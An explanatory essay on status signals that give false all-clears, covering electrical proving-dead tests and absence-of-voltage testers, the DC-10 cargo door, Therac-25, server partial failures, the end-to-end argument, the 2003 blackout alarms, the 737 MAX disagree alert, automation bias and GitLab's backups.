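Trying to start a machine is a good test of whether its power is off only if the machine would start with the power on. A jammed machine stays still either way, so its failure to start is very weak evidence that the power is off (a likelihood ratio close to 1). OSHA's letter says that a test instrument is particularly suitable for jammed equipment.

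People who work on electrical parts need a stricter check, because a conductor can be live without anything moving. For this work, section 1910.333 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Selection and use of work practices* (2022), as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a qualified person to operate the controls to confirm that the equipment can't restart, and to use test equipment on the parts that workers will be exposed to.

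The test must also detect voltage that doesn't come through the open switch. A live cable can induce voltage in a cable beside it, and a second source can feed a circuit from the far end (backfeed). In both cases, a sensor on the switch would correctly show "open" while the conductor was dangerous to touch.

The consultant had asked OSHA whether a set of LEDs wired permanently to the disconnect switch could replace these checks. The LEDs would light if any phase (supply conductor) was live. OSHA said no, and allowed the lights only as a "redundant indicator" that the switch was open. It said the lights could not give the required assurance about induced voltage and backfeed, and that testing away from the place of work doesn't protect someone who has isolated the wrong circuit. Like any lamp that lights only as a warning, the LEDs could also stay dark while a conductor was live, because a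 broken connection to the conductors could disable both the main set and the spare one.

In Britain, the Electricity at Work Regulations 1989 likewise allow live work in few circumstances, and people should work on dead systems wherever possible, according to HSE's *Electrical test equipment for use on low voltage electrical systems* (2015). British electricians call the final check "proving dead". *Proving Dead*, an article on HSE Blog, a safety website separate from the regulator, distinguishes this check from isolation, which cuts off the source but doesn't show that there is no voltage at the point of work.

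### The live-dead-live test

A tester that reads zero may be touching a dead conductor, or it may have a flat battery. The *live-dead-live* test distinguishes the two by trying the tester on a known live source before and after the measurement.

| Step | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Try the tester on a live source | A flat battery, wrong setting or broken lead at the start | A failure on the way to the conductor |
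| Test the conductor | Voltage from a stuck switch, induction or backfeed | Whether the tester still works, and whether this is the right conductor |
| Try the tester on the live source again | A failure since the first check, such as a loose lead | A fault that came and went between the checks, and power that returns later |

The second check on the live source matters more than the first. If the tester works afterwards, it very probably worked on the conductor too, whereas the first check can't rule out a failure a minute later. The first check still catches a faulty tester before anyone uses it on the conductor, and it may reveal an intermittent fault. OSHA's 2012 letter quotes a version of the rule that mentions only the later check. FindLaw's copy, current to January 2025, requires both for circuits above 600 volts. Reliable Plant's *Electrical safety* says NFPA 70E, the main American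 standard for electrical safety at work, also requires the live-dead-live test.

The risks depend on the tester used. HSE Blog recommends a purpose-built two-pole voltage indicator and rules out multimeters because their detachable leads can come loose unnoticed. Fluke's *Electrical testing safety*, from a company that makes meters, prefers a multimeter with a low-impedance setting. It warns against proximity testers, which sense voltage without touching the conductor and may not respond, and notes that older solenoid testers have problems below about 70 to 90 volts. A solenoid tester with this weakness would pass both checks on a 480-volt supply but could still miss 60 volts on the conductor being tested.

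Electricians also have to test the conductors in the right combinations. HSE Blog lists three tests for a single-phase circuit and ten for a three-phase one, covering every pair among the phases, neutral and earth. If a fault feeds two phases from the same source, the voltage between them is zero although each is live to earth. Testing only between those two would therefore wrongly indicate that the circuit was dead, even with a working tester.

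Suppose, as an invented example, that a conductor stays live after 1 lockout in 200 and the tester doesn't work on 1 occasion in 100. If the electrician didn't check the tester on a live source, it would read zero on a live conductor in 1 job in 20,000. The live-dead-live test would still miss a tester failure that began after the first check and ended before the second. If 1 in 100 of those tester failures were of this kind, the test would cut the rate of false zeros to 1 in 2 million.

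Now suppose that in 1 job in 10,000 the electrician isolates and tests one circuit, then works on its live neighbour. That risk is 200 times the remaining risk from the tester, and further checks of the tester won't reduce it. One wrong label can cause a common-cause failure by leading someone to both the wrong switch and the wrong test point. If the electrician tests the exact parts they are about to touch, the test no longer depends on the label, and the tester would show that those parts are live.

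Power can also return after a correct test. Besides locks, NFPA 70E calls for temporary grounding where induced voltage is possible or where a live conductor could touch the dead one. Workers connect the conductors to earth through a low-resistance path, so that if power returns, a large current flows at once and blows the fuse or trips the circuit breaker. Like the lock, the grounding protects workers without anyone having to notice a signal.

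### Absence-of-voltage testers

Some of OSHA's objections to the LEDs would not apply to a better device. An *absence-of-voltage tester* is a permanently mounted device for verifying that a circuit has no power, according to UL 1436, a product safety standard quoted in I-Gard (2021). It has leads to the conductors inside the equipment and a button and lights on the outside. Panduit, a manufacturer that says it invented the category, dates its first model to 2017 in *NFPA 70e Technical Committee* (2026).

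When someone presses the button, the tester performs its own version of live-dead-live. The order varies between designs, but the main steps are:

1. The tester applies a known voltage to its measuring circuit and confirms that the circuit detects it.
2. It checks that its leads are touching the conductors. One way is to run two leads to each conductor and send a small signal out along one and back along the other, so that a loose lead breaks the loop.
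3. It measures the voltage between each pair of phases and between each phase and ground.
4. It repeats the check on its measuring circuit and lights a green lamp only if every step has succeeded.

An electrician using a portable tester can see that the probes are touching the metal. A built-in device has to check that its leads are still connected, because a detached lead gives a reading of zero, just as a dead conductor does.

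The green lamp needs a battery or other separate supply, since the main circuit should be dead when it lights. If the battery runs down or the electronics freeze partway through the test, the lamp stays dark. The worker then has no result and has to use a portable tester, whereas the LEDs in OSHA's letter went dark to indicate "safe". The worker could also spot a green lamp that had stuck on, because it would be lit before anyone pressed the button.

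NFPA 70E, a standard published by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), allows such a tester to replace the portable one under four conditions set out in committee minutes (NFPA, 2025).

| Condition | How the device could otherwise mislead |
|---|---|
| The tester is permanently mounted according to the maker's instructions and tests the conductors at the point of work | It could correctly report a dead conductor somewhere else |
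| It is listed and labelled for testing for the absence of voltage | Only the maker would have judged whether the design was suitable |
| It tests between phases and from each phase to ground | It could miss voltage that appears only in some combinations |
| Someone or something verifies it on a known voltage before and after each test | It could have stopped working |

The standard thus lets a built-in signal replace a separate test when the signal comes from the conductors themselves, the device proves that it works each time, and a fault is likely to leave the lamp dark. These requirements go further than an ordinary self-test, which may check the electronics but not their contact with the conductor. The known voltage comes from inside the device, though, so one design mistake could affect both the self-test and the measurement. Listing helps because people outside the manufacturer assess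 the design.

The contact check doesn't show which conductors the leads are touching. If the installer attached them to the neighbouring circuit, the lamp would light green for the wrong conductors every time. The exception also covers only one of the procedure's eight steps. Workers still have to find every source of power, open the switches, release stored energy and apply the locks.

### What practitioners dispute

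The main argument for built-in testers is that testing by hand is dangerous. A trainer and former electrical contractor writing in The Daily Reporter (2026) recommends them because workers no longer have to choose a portable tester, put on protective clothing and reach close to conductors that may be live. IAEI Magazine, which is written for electrical inspectors, cites an industry study in which 18.3 per cent of facilities had injuries when staff tested with handheld meters. Because that figure is a percentage of facilities rather than tests, it doesn't give the risk of a single test.

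It is possible to say how reliable a built-in tester would have to be. Let *h* be the chance that testing a live conductor by hand injures the electrician, *m* the chance that the portable tester misses the voltage, and *g* the chance that the built-in tester shows green on a live conductor. If every missed voltage leads to an injury, the built-in tester is safer when

*g* < *h* + *m*

The lockout failure rate doesn't affect this comparison, because both methods are used on the same live conductors. If *h* were 1 in 1,000 and *m* 1 in 10,000, the built-in tester would be safer as long as it showed a false green on fewer than about 1 in 900 live conductors. A separate check that endangers the person making it can therefore be less safe than a good built-in signal, even if it is more accurate.

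The standard has become stricter about which devices qualify. The 2018 edition of NFPA 70E allowed permanently mounted test devices in general, according to IAEI Magazine, but the 2021 edition narrowed the exception to absence-of-voltage testers, according to a guide from Panduit. IAEI Magazine reports that companies promoted voltage indicators and test ports for the job after the 2018 edition. Incident rates did not fall. This is weak evidence against the devices, because overall rates include accidents unrelated to verification, but it doesn't support the claim that they made work safer. Neither these rates nor the 18.3 per cent figure shows how many people were hurt because they skipped the test.

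Manufacturers still disagree about test points, which are sockets on the outside of a cabinet for a portable meter. Graceport, which supports them, argues that an electrician using one is still testing with a portable instrument and so meets the main rule without the exception. Panduit says the NFPA committee rejected this reading after its August 2025 meeting, and that permanently mounted equipment used with a portable meter must also meet the exception's conditions. Each company's interpretation favours its own approach, but Panduit has the better technical argument. Trying the meter on a live source proves the meter works, but doesn't test the wire between the socket and the conductor. If that wire has broken, the meter passes both checks and still reads zero on a live circuit.

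ISHN's *Obsoleting the absence of voltage test* asks whether electricians will trust the built-in testers, and how OSHA will judge them against the familiar voltmeter. OSHA's 2012 letter doesn't settle this, since it concerned simple indicator lights and came five years before Panduit's first tester. But OSHA's insistence in that letter on testing the parts workers will touch still matters, because a tester on the main switch can't detect backfeed into a section of the circuit beyond another open switch.

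Even a correct reading of zero volts at the right place does not always show that a circuit is safe. Some circuits, such as those for airfield lighting, hold the current steady while the voltage varies. Brainfiller's *2027 NFPA 70E* explains that such a circuit can run at a low voltage and still be dangerous. If someone removes a lamp, the transformer that supplies it can produce a hazardous voltage at the empty connection. An electrician therefore has to use an ammeter to confirm that no current is flowing. Phillips (2026), a member of the standard's committee, writes in *2027 NFPA 70E Update* that the new edition will require additional tests wherever a voltage test alone can't show that equipment has no power.

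## Signals that measure something other than the protected state

Many status signals work as built but measure something that usually accompanies the protected state, not the state itself. A voltmeter on an airfield lighting circuit, for example, can be accurate and still fail to show a danger. Self-tests and repairs don't help, because nothing in the signal is broken.

| What the signal reads | What people take it to show | How the two come apart |
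|---|---|---|
| An order | The outcome | The equipment doesn't carry out the order, as with the relief valve at Three Mile Island |
| One part | The whole | That part moves or responds while another part doesn't |
| The value someone entered | The value the machine is using | The entry never reaches the machinery |
| An earlier moment | The present | The state changes after the reading |
| A receipt from partway along | Final delivery | Something loses or damages the contents later on |

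A signal that measures something other than the protected state can't register some faults, however well it is made. Those faults set a lower limit on its false all-clear rate. The same is true of a command signal.

### The DC-10 cargo door

The rear cargo door of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 airliner opened outwards, so the air pressure inside pushed against its latches throughout a flight. To close the door, an electric motor first drove four latches around rollers on the door sill until they passed a centre point, where pressure on the door could no longer force them back. A ground worker then closed a handle on the outside, which slid a pin behind each latch and shut a small vent door. If the latches had stopped short, the pins were supposed to hit them and stop the handle from closing. The vent door would then stay open, and the aircraft couldn't build up pressure.

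All four pins sat on one sliding bar, the lock tube. One end of the tube worked a switch that turned off a warning light in the cockpit, so the light going out showed only that this end had moved. The crew had to infer that the pins were in place, and from this infer that the latches had closed.

On 12 June 1972 the door came off American Airlines Flight 96 at about 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables that ran through it. The crew still landed the plane, and 11 of the 67 people on board had minor injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973), the latches had not closed fully, and the agent who shut the door had forced the handle with his knee.

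In a test, the manufacturer found that about 120 pounds of force would close the handle without engaging the pins. The force bent the lock tube until its end touched the arm of the warning switch, and the arm had to move less than an eighth of an inch to turn off the warning light. The NTSB concluded that the same thing had probably happened on Flight 96, in which case the force that closed the handle also turned off the light.

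The NTSB recommended making it physically impossible to close the handle unless the pins were fully engaged. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, drafted a mandatory order but then accepted McDonnell Douglas's proposal to issue service bulletins instead, which airlines did not have to follow. On 3 March 1974, the same kind of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10, Flight 981, about ten minutes after the plane left Paris. The floor collapsed and cut the cables to the tail, and the crash killed all 346 people on board.

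The light had again gone out too early, this time because of spacers on the end of the lock tube. *Engines and latch TC-JAV* (2008) reports that the French commission of inquiry repaired the locking mechanism from the wreckage and tested it. The ten thin spacers, 15.9 millimetres thick in all, caused the switch to turn the light off while the pins were still 3 millimetres away from the flanges they had to pass behind. The maintenance manual limits that gap to 2 millimetres even when the door is unlocked.

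The pins were also badly adjusted. In the locked position they should have reached 6.35 millimetres beyond the flanges, but they stopped 1.6 millimetres short of the flanges' rear face. With the correct setting, nobody could have forced the handle. On a similar door with Flight 981's settings, about 50 pounds of force was enough to do so, and the man who closed the door in Paris had noticed nothing unusual. The spacers made the pin adjustment harder to correct, because moving the pins to the right position would have damaged the switch.

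The closed handle, closed vent door and dark warning light that indicated a locked door all depended on the same linkage, and bending it could produce all three at once even if the door was not locked. The only separate check was a small view port through which someone could see the pins. Nobody looked through it, and the FAA adds that it was too narrow for easy inspection. The maintenance records showed that the manufacturer had fitted a plate to stop people forcing the handle, but the plate was missing.

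The FAA's *AD 74-08-04* (1974), as later amended, required airlines to modify the existing switches and install a second warning system with proximity switches, which sense a nearby part without touching it. New design rules required a way to inspect the locks of outward-opening doors directly. They also required that a door that wasn't fully locked prevent the aircraft from reaching an unsafe pressure, which would protect the passengers even if everyone misread the light.

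### The Therac-25

A DC-10 crew knew that the warning light stood for a mechanism elsewhere in the aircraft. A computer screen can make the difference between a signal and what it represents harder to notice, because it displays typed values in the same way as measurements. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a radiation machine whose actual settings differed from the values typed. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed 11 of these machines, and six patients are known to have received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

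The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, the beam carried about 100 times as much current and passed through a target and a filter before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode.

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key until she was back at the bottom of the screen, which displayed "verified" and "beam ready". She started the treatment, and the patient felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. Leveson and Turner reconstruct what the software had done:

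1. When the cursor first reached the bottom line, the program treated the prescription as complete and began to set up the beam for X-rays.
2. Setting the magnets took about 8 seconds, but the program looked for changes only during the first part of that time.
3. The operator made her correction and returned to the bottom line before the 8 seconds were up.
4. The screen showed the new entry, and a separate part of the program positioned the turntable to match it. The beam kept its X-ray settings.
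5. The program had no check that would have caught the mismatch.

The screen therefore showed the entered value instead of the actual one. The program's marker for "data entry complete" also recorded that the cursor had reached the bottom line at some point, not whether it was still there.

According to Leveson and Turner, "verified" meant that the values staff had set by hand in the treatment room, such as the angle of the machine, matched those on the console. Originally operators had to type these values in again, so a match was some evidence that both were right. When operators complained that this took too long, AECL let them copy the values across with the return key. A copied value always matches its original, just as Roxanne's fuel gauge always matched her belief about the tank, so a match produced this way was not evidence that either value was right.

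After the beam fired, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The screen showed 6 units delivered of the 202 requested. The operator was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to continue and gave the patient a second dose. Neither the video nor the audio monitor in the treatment room was working, so she could not see or hear him. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the 180 he was due to receive. He died five months later. A second patient at the same hospital died after the same sequence of keystrokes in April.

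The figure of 6 units came from ion chambers, which measure the beam itself. They were in the right place, but the beam was so intense that it overwhelmed them and they gave a low reading. Leveson and Turner point out that the patients' reactions were the only real sign of how serious the problem was.

The older Therac-20 allows a nearly controlled comparison, because its software contained the same error. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped on his Therac-20 as often as three times a week whenever new students began using it. He traced this to certain sequences of edits. According to Leveson and Turner, no patient was at risk, because the Therac-20 had separate electrical circuits that kept the beam from turning on. AECL left these circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied mainly on software. But staff saw only a blown fuse each time the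 Therac-20's circuits worked, so nobody recognised the software error until after the Therac-25 accidents.

A separate check would have helped only if it measured the right thing. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant had advised fitting an independent sensor to show the turntable's position, but AECL did not do so at the time. If the turntable at Tyler followed the corrected entry, as the reconstruction implies, such a sensor would have confirmed the position shown on the screen. The danger came from combining that position with an X-ray beam. AECL later added a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse. The circuit doesn't depend on what anyone typed or where the turntable is, so it also covers errors that nobody has found yet.

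AECL first responded to the Hamilton overdose by blaming a switch, improving it and claiming that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited this claim as a reason they had not suspected an overdose when a patient developed burns. In a 30-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) found that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

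### Servers that respond but can't do their work

The server programs behind websites and databases usually have a *health check*, a short query that a monitoring program sends every few seconds. If the server replies, the monitor counts it as healthy. A reply shows that the part of the server handling these queries is running, but other parts may have stopped.

Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, describe an incident in ZooKeeper, a program that helps groups of servers coordinate. For more than ten minutes, users could read data but not write it. ZooKeeper's built-in health query, "ruok" ("are you OK?"), kept returning "imok". One part of the program had stalled while sending data over the network and was holding a lock that every write needed, but the part that handled health queries didn't need that lock.

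Lou and colleagues call this a *partial failure*, in which a program keeps running but some of its functions stop, become very slow or give wrong results. They studied 100 real cases from five mature systems and found many different causes. Most appeared only under the particular conditions of live use, so tests before release would often have missed them. The sample consists of failures that someone noticed and reported, so it can't show how common partial failures are or how many go undetected.

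Lou and colleagues built a tool to catch them. It picks out a program's riskier operations, such as writing to a disk or waiting for a lock, and generates small checkers that try the same operations while the program runs. A checker gets stuck when the real operation would. The checkers detected 20 of the 22 real failures that the team reproduced, half of them within about 4 seconds, and located the faulty part in 18. They also exposed a previously unknown bug in ZooKeeper.

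Two misses in 22 cases is a false all-clear rate of 9 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 29 per cent. The checkers also run inside the program they monitor, so a crash stops both, but an ordinary health check from outside easily detects a crash.

Partial failures still occur in well-tested software. In *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems with Inferred Abstract States*, Wu, Pan and Huang (2024) injected faults into the latest releases of six popular systems and found 20 new bugs that stop some services while others keep running.

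Huang, Guo and colleagues, in *Gray Failure* (2017), look at the same problem from the point of view of those who depend on the system. They argue from experience with large cloud services, not from a count of cases. In a *gray failure*, at least one application detects that a system isn't working while the monitor registers it as healthy, a difference they call *differential observability*. Whether a fault is gray therefore depends on what the monitor and the applications can each detect. For example, a monitor that sends one small query a minute may miss packet loss that is ruinous for a customer who moves large files.

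The difference between what a monitor measures and what customers experience can grow with scale. Suppose each server in a group fails to respond to 1 request in 1,000, and the monitor raises an alarm only after three failed health checks in a row. If failures are independent, a given server will trigger the alarm about once in a billion sets of three checks. But a web page that needs data from 100 of these servers will be incomplete almost 1 time in 10, usually without any alarm.

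The obvious remedy is a health check that does what customers do, such as writing a record and reading it back. This tests more of the system, but it adds work and can cause false alarms. If every server's health check writes to the same database, a brief database fault makes all the servers look unhealthy at once. Software that automatically removes unhealthy servers may then remove all of them, including those that could still serve pages from their own memory. Operators can reduce this risk by using the fuller check to alert a person and the simple one to remove servers, or by limiting how many servers the software may remove at once.

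### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark gave a general reason for checking at the point of use in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another:

1. Computer A reads the file from its disk into memory.
2. Its software divides the file into packets.
3. The network carries the packets to computer B.
4. Software on B puts them back together.
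5. B writes the file to its disk.

Something can go wrong at every step. A's disk may return the wrong data, either computer may make an error while copying data within its memory, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either machine may crash partway through. The network's confirmation that every packet has arrived rules out only the errors in step 3, so the file on B's disk can still be wrong.

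Saltzer, Reed and Clark describe a solution that compares the two ends. A keeps a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the whole contents of the file. After writing the file, B reads it back from the disk, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two numbers differ, A starts again. This catches an error at any of the five steps, and nobody has to list the possible errors in advance.

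"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at MIT where programmers assumed that a network delivered data reliably because it checked packets on each link between machines. One machine that relayed packets had a fault that occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data in its memory. The link checks still passed because the damage happened inside the machine, between links. The fault corrupted parts of an operating system's source code before anyone noticed, and the owners had to compare the files with old printouts by hand.

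Improving the network therefore can't make the final check unnecessary. Suppose the network damages 1 file in 10,000 and the other four steps together damage 1 in 20,000. A perfect network would still leave 1 bad file in 20,000. The final check catches nearly all errors of both kinds, whether or not the network is perfect.

Checks along the way can still save time. If the network loses 1 packet in 10,000, a file of 10,000 packets arrives complete 37 per cent of the time, so A would need to send it 2.7 times on average. A file of 100,000 packets would arrive complete about once in 22,000 attempts. If the network detects and resends most lost packets, leaving 1 in 10 million missing, the larger file arrives complete 99 per cent of the time. Saltzer, Reed and Clark therefore treat network reliability as a way to improve performance, and leave the application to confirm that the file is correct.

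### Limits of a final check

B has to read the whole file again for each final check, so a nightly backup of 10 terabytes means reading another 10 terabytes. Sending back a checksum instead of the file keeps network traffic low, but a damaged file could still have the right checksum. For random damage and a 32-bit checksum, the chance is about 1 in 4 billion.

People also have to decide where the end is. If B reads the file back from a temporary copy in memory, the check misses an error in writing to the disk. If the original was already damaged when A calculated the checksum, B will hold an exact copy of a damaged file. Even an exact copy may not be enough for a backup, because restoring the data also requires the right password and software that can open the file. Only a trial restoration tests all of this together.

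A more serious limit is that the file-transfer check comes after the work is done. That is acceptable for a file, which A can send again, but not for a dose of radiation, which can't be undone. On the Therac-25, the earliest reliable evidence of the final result was the patient's injury, so a useful check had to come earlier, at the first pulse of the beam. Similarly, a cargo door is fully tested only at altitude, when the passengers already depend on it. When the outcome is irreversible, designers have to accept a less direct reading that comes in time, and then find out which faults it would miss.

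The state can also change after a correct check. On 24 February 1989, a cargo door opened on United Airlines Flight 811, a Boeing 747 climbing out of Honolulu, and nine passengers were lost at sea. In the FAA's account, a faulty switch or faulty wiring let the motor drive the latches towards the open position after the door was closed and before take-off. A worker who inspected the latches as the door closed could have found them correctly shut.

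A sensor that keeps reading until the moment of use reduces this problem if it reads the part that can move. The FAA's *NTSB recommendations* describes a cargo door modification that a 1990 order made mandatory. The existing switch read the position of the cargo door's pressure-relief doors. The modification added a separate switch for the latches and others for the cargo door itself, and the warning light comes on if any of them fails to register.

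Stored data aren't used at one particular time, so their owners have to check them repeatedly. As with proof tests on idle equipment, more frequent checks shorten the time that faults go unnoticed. Comparing checksums monthly instead of yearly cuts the average share of copies with undetected damage to about a twelfth of the yearly-check level, but requires twelve times as much reading.

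## Signals whose source has failed, fallen silent or been made to lie

The warning light on the DC-10 and the health check in ZooKeeper worked as designed but measured the wrong thing. A status signal can also mislead people because its source has broken down, its messages no longer reach anyone, or someone built it to deceive. These faults need different remedies.

| What goes wrong | Case | What could have exposed it |
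|---|---|---|
| A warning system doesn't work, and people take its silence as an all-clear | FirstEnergy's alarms, 2003; an alert on the Boeing 737 MAX | A test alarm |
| A failure notice never arrives | GitLab's backups, 2017 | A trial restoration |
| A computer reads an error message as a measurement | Ariane 5 Flight 501, 1996 | A separate marker for "no valid reading" |
| A processor calculates wrongly and reports no error | Defective processors in data centres | The same calculation on another processor |
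| Software behaves properly only during tests | Volkswagen's diesel cars | Measurement on the road |

### FirstEnergy's control room

On 14 August 2003 a blackout left 50 million people in North America without power. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, investigators put much of the blame on FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company whose operators did not know their alarms had failed.

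Grid operators can't watch thousands of readings at once, so they rely on software that compares the readings with set limits and raises an alarm when something important changes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found in its official report, *August 14th Blackout*, that FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. while handling a single event. The rest of the system kept collecting correct data, which the operators could still have found by searching their screens. But they had no prompt to search, because FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself.

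Over the next hour and a half, the computer staff twice missed the fault while power lines began to shut off:

1. At 2:41 the server running the alarm software failed. A backup server took over the software in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Both servers automatically paged the computer staff, who did not tell the operators.
2. At 3:05 a high-voltage line touched a tree and shut off, although it was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load.
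3. At 3:08 the computer staff finished restarting the main server. Its start-up diagnostics found every expected process running, but the alarm software was still frozen. The staff did not ask the operators whether the alarms had come back.
4. At 3:32 and 3:41 two more lines shut off after touching trees.
5. At 3:42 an operator told the computer staff that the alarms weren't working, which was the first they knew of it.

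FirstEnergy's operators trusted the absence of alarms over direct reports of trouble. When a neighbouring company phoned about a line that had briefly shut off at 2:27, the operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant.

The lack of alarms should have made the operators suspicious. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, notes that scores of routine alarms would normally have come in during the hour and a half before the operators suspected a fault. If "scores" means 40, and alarms arrive at random, working software would produce no alarms in a ten-minute period about 1 time in 85, whereas stalled software would never produce any. An operator who initially put the chance of a stall at 1 in 1,000 should have raised it to about 8 per cent after ten minutes without an alarm and 88 per cent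 after twenty. Real alarms come in clusters, which weakens this evidence, but 90 minutes is a very long gap.

The alarm failure was one of several causes of the blackout. NERC also blames FirstEnergy for letting trees grow too close to its lines, and the company's regional coordinator for giving poor support. Working alarms would have given the operators about an hour to respond between the first line failure and 4:06, when the loss of another line started a cascade that was very hard to stop. It isn't certain that they would have used that hour well.

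### The 737 MAX disagree alert

Unlike FirstEnergy's alarms, which had worked until that afternoon, one alert on most Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had never worked. An "AOA Disagree" message was supposed to appear if the vanes that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, gave conflicting readings. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), Boeing had told airlines that this alert was standard.

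But the software had linked the alert to a separate, optional angle-of-attack display. Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn’t Work* (2019) reports that only about a fifth of buyers chose the display. The alert did not work on the other aircraft, including the two that crashed as Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302.

When no alert appeared, a pilot who thought the alert was standard would have taken that as good evidence that the vanes agreed. On an aircraft without the display, it was no evidence. A pilot who knew only that one aircraft in five had a working alert should have lowered the odds of a disagreement by no more than a fifth.

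Boeing's engineers found the problem in 2017. The company waited 13 months before telling the FAA in November 2018, according to an agency official quoted in a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2019). The Lion Air aircraft had already crashed. Also that November, Boeing sent operators a bulletin that described the alert as working only on aircraft with the optional display, according to AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019). Airlines could then tell which of their aircraft lacked a working alert.

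Boeing maintained that the missing alert did not affect safety, and a review board it convened in December 2018 agreed. According to Aviation News Online's *Boeing issues statement on 737 MAX disagree alert*, Boeing argued that pilots' procedures rely on airspeed, attitude, altitude and a stall warning that shakes the control column, not on this alert. That is a reasonable argument against the claim that the alert would have prevented the crashes. In the Lion Air crash, software pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and an alert would not have stopped the software. But the alert could have given a crew or a mechanic reason to suspect the sensor, and Boeing's judgement that it was unnecessary did not justify letting airlines believe they had it.

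Feeding two conflicting readings into an aircraft without the optional display, a simple test, would have exposed the fault because the alert would not have appeared. An aircraft with the display would have passed the same test. When a warning depends on which options the customer bought, testing one version of the product is therefore weak evidence that the warning works in others.

### Why people miss what an aid does not report

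FirstEnergy's operators had correct data on their screens and did not look at it. An experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) helps to explain this kind of lapse. It compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system for them. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives the details.

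Eighty students used a joystick to follow a target while watching a map and four gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). The map and gauges had shown the events to both groups.

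Too much faith in the aid's accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference, because the students who used it guessed on average that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments tended to miss more events. Apparently, people can stop watching the instruments themselves even when they know that an aid is fallible.

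On six other occasions the aid wrongly recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and students took that action 65 per cent of the time. Only one student avoided the mistake all six times.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But if the events the aid misses are the dangerous ones, there could be more accidents despite the higher average score.

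The behavior of students in a laboratory is a limited guide to that of trained operators, but experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulation in which nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. Five other indicators could have shown that there was no fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one. Because the system gave a false alarm rather than staying silent, the simulation supports only the more general point that people often fail to check an automated aid against their other instruments. Alberdi (2009) warns that training and new procedures, the usual responses to such lapses, don't address all their causes.

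### Testing the alarm

The more reliable remedy is to make a warning system's failure noticeable. In one method, a program sends a message, called a *heartbeat*, to a separate monitor at regular intervals, and the monitor raises an alarm if the messages stop. NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)*, a standard for grid control rooms, calls for a monitor that notifies operators when their alarm software fails.

An earlier draft required this monitor to be "independent". NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that the word was removed for clarity, and that the monitor may be part of the same computer system as long as a stall in the alarm software doesn't disable it too. This is a sensible definition of independence because it specifies a fault that the monitor and the alarm software must not share. However, it doesn't rule out other shared faults, such as a loss of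 power to both.

A heartbeat can also continue after the useful part of a program has stopped, as ZooKeeper's "imok" replies did. A test alarm covers more, because software feeds in an artificial out-of-limits reading and then checks that the alarm appears on the operator's screen. If FirstEnergy had done this every ten minutes, someone could have learned of the failure by about 2:24, roughly 40 minutes before the first of the three lines shut off. Even a single test after the restart at 3:08 would have revealed it before the second line failed.

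Sending a test alarm every ten minutes produces 144 alarms a day. Operators would soon ignore them, so software should monitor the tests and alert people only when one fails to arrive. That software can fail too. A lamp that stays lit only while test alarms keep arriving would go dark if any part of the system stopped, but someone has to notice that it is dark. A battery-powered buzzer that sounds unless each successful test resets it is harder to miss. Neither device can show that a real alarm would get through if it takes a different route from the test.

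### GitLab's backups

A system can detect its own failure and send a warning that nobody receives. On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which runs a website where programmers store and share code, was trying to repair the copying of data between two servers when he deleted the database on the wrong one. He noticed after a second or two, but only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained, according to notes from the time (GitLab, 2017).

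The engineers looked for a backup, but the regular backup program appeared to be producing files of only a few bytes, probably because its version did not match the database's. GitLab (2017) later wrote that finding and using the backups had "failed completely".

The backup program sent an email whenever it failed. But according to the software blogger Vivian Voss, the receiving system had been rejecting these emails for months because of an unrelated change to the company's email security. Staff took the lack of failure emails to mean that the backups were working. Since no failure email could arrive, its absence was equally likely whether the backups worked or failed (a likelihood ratio of 1).

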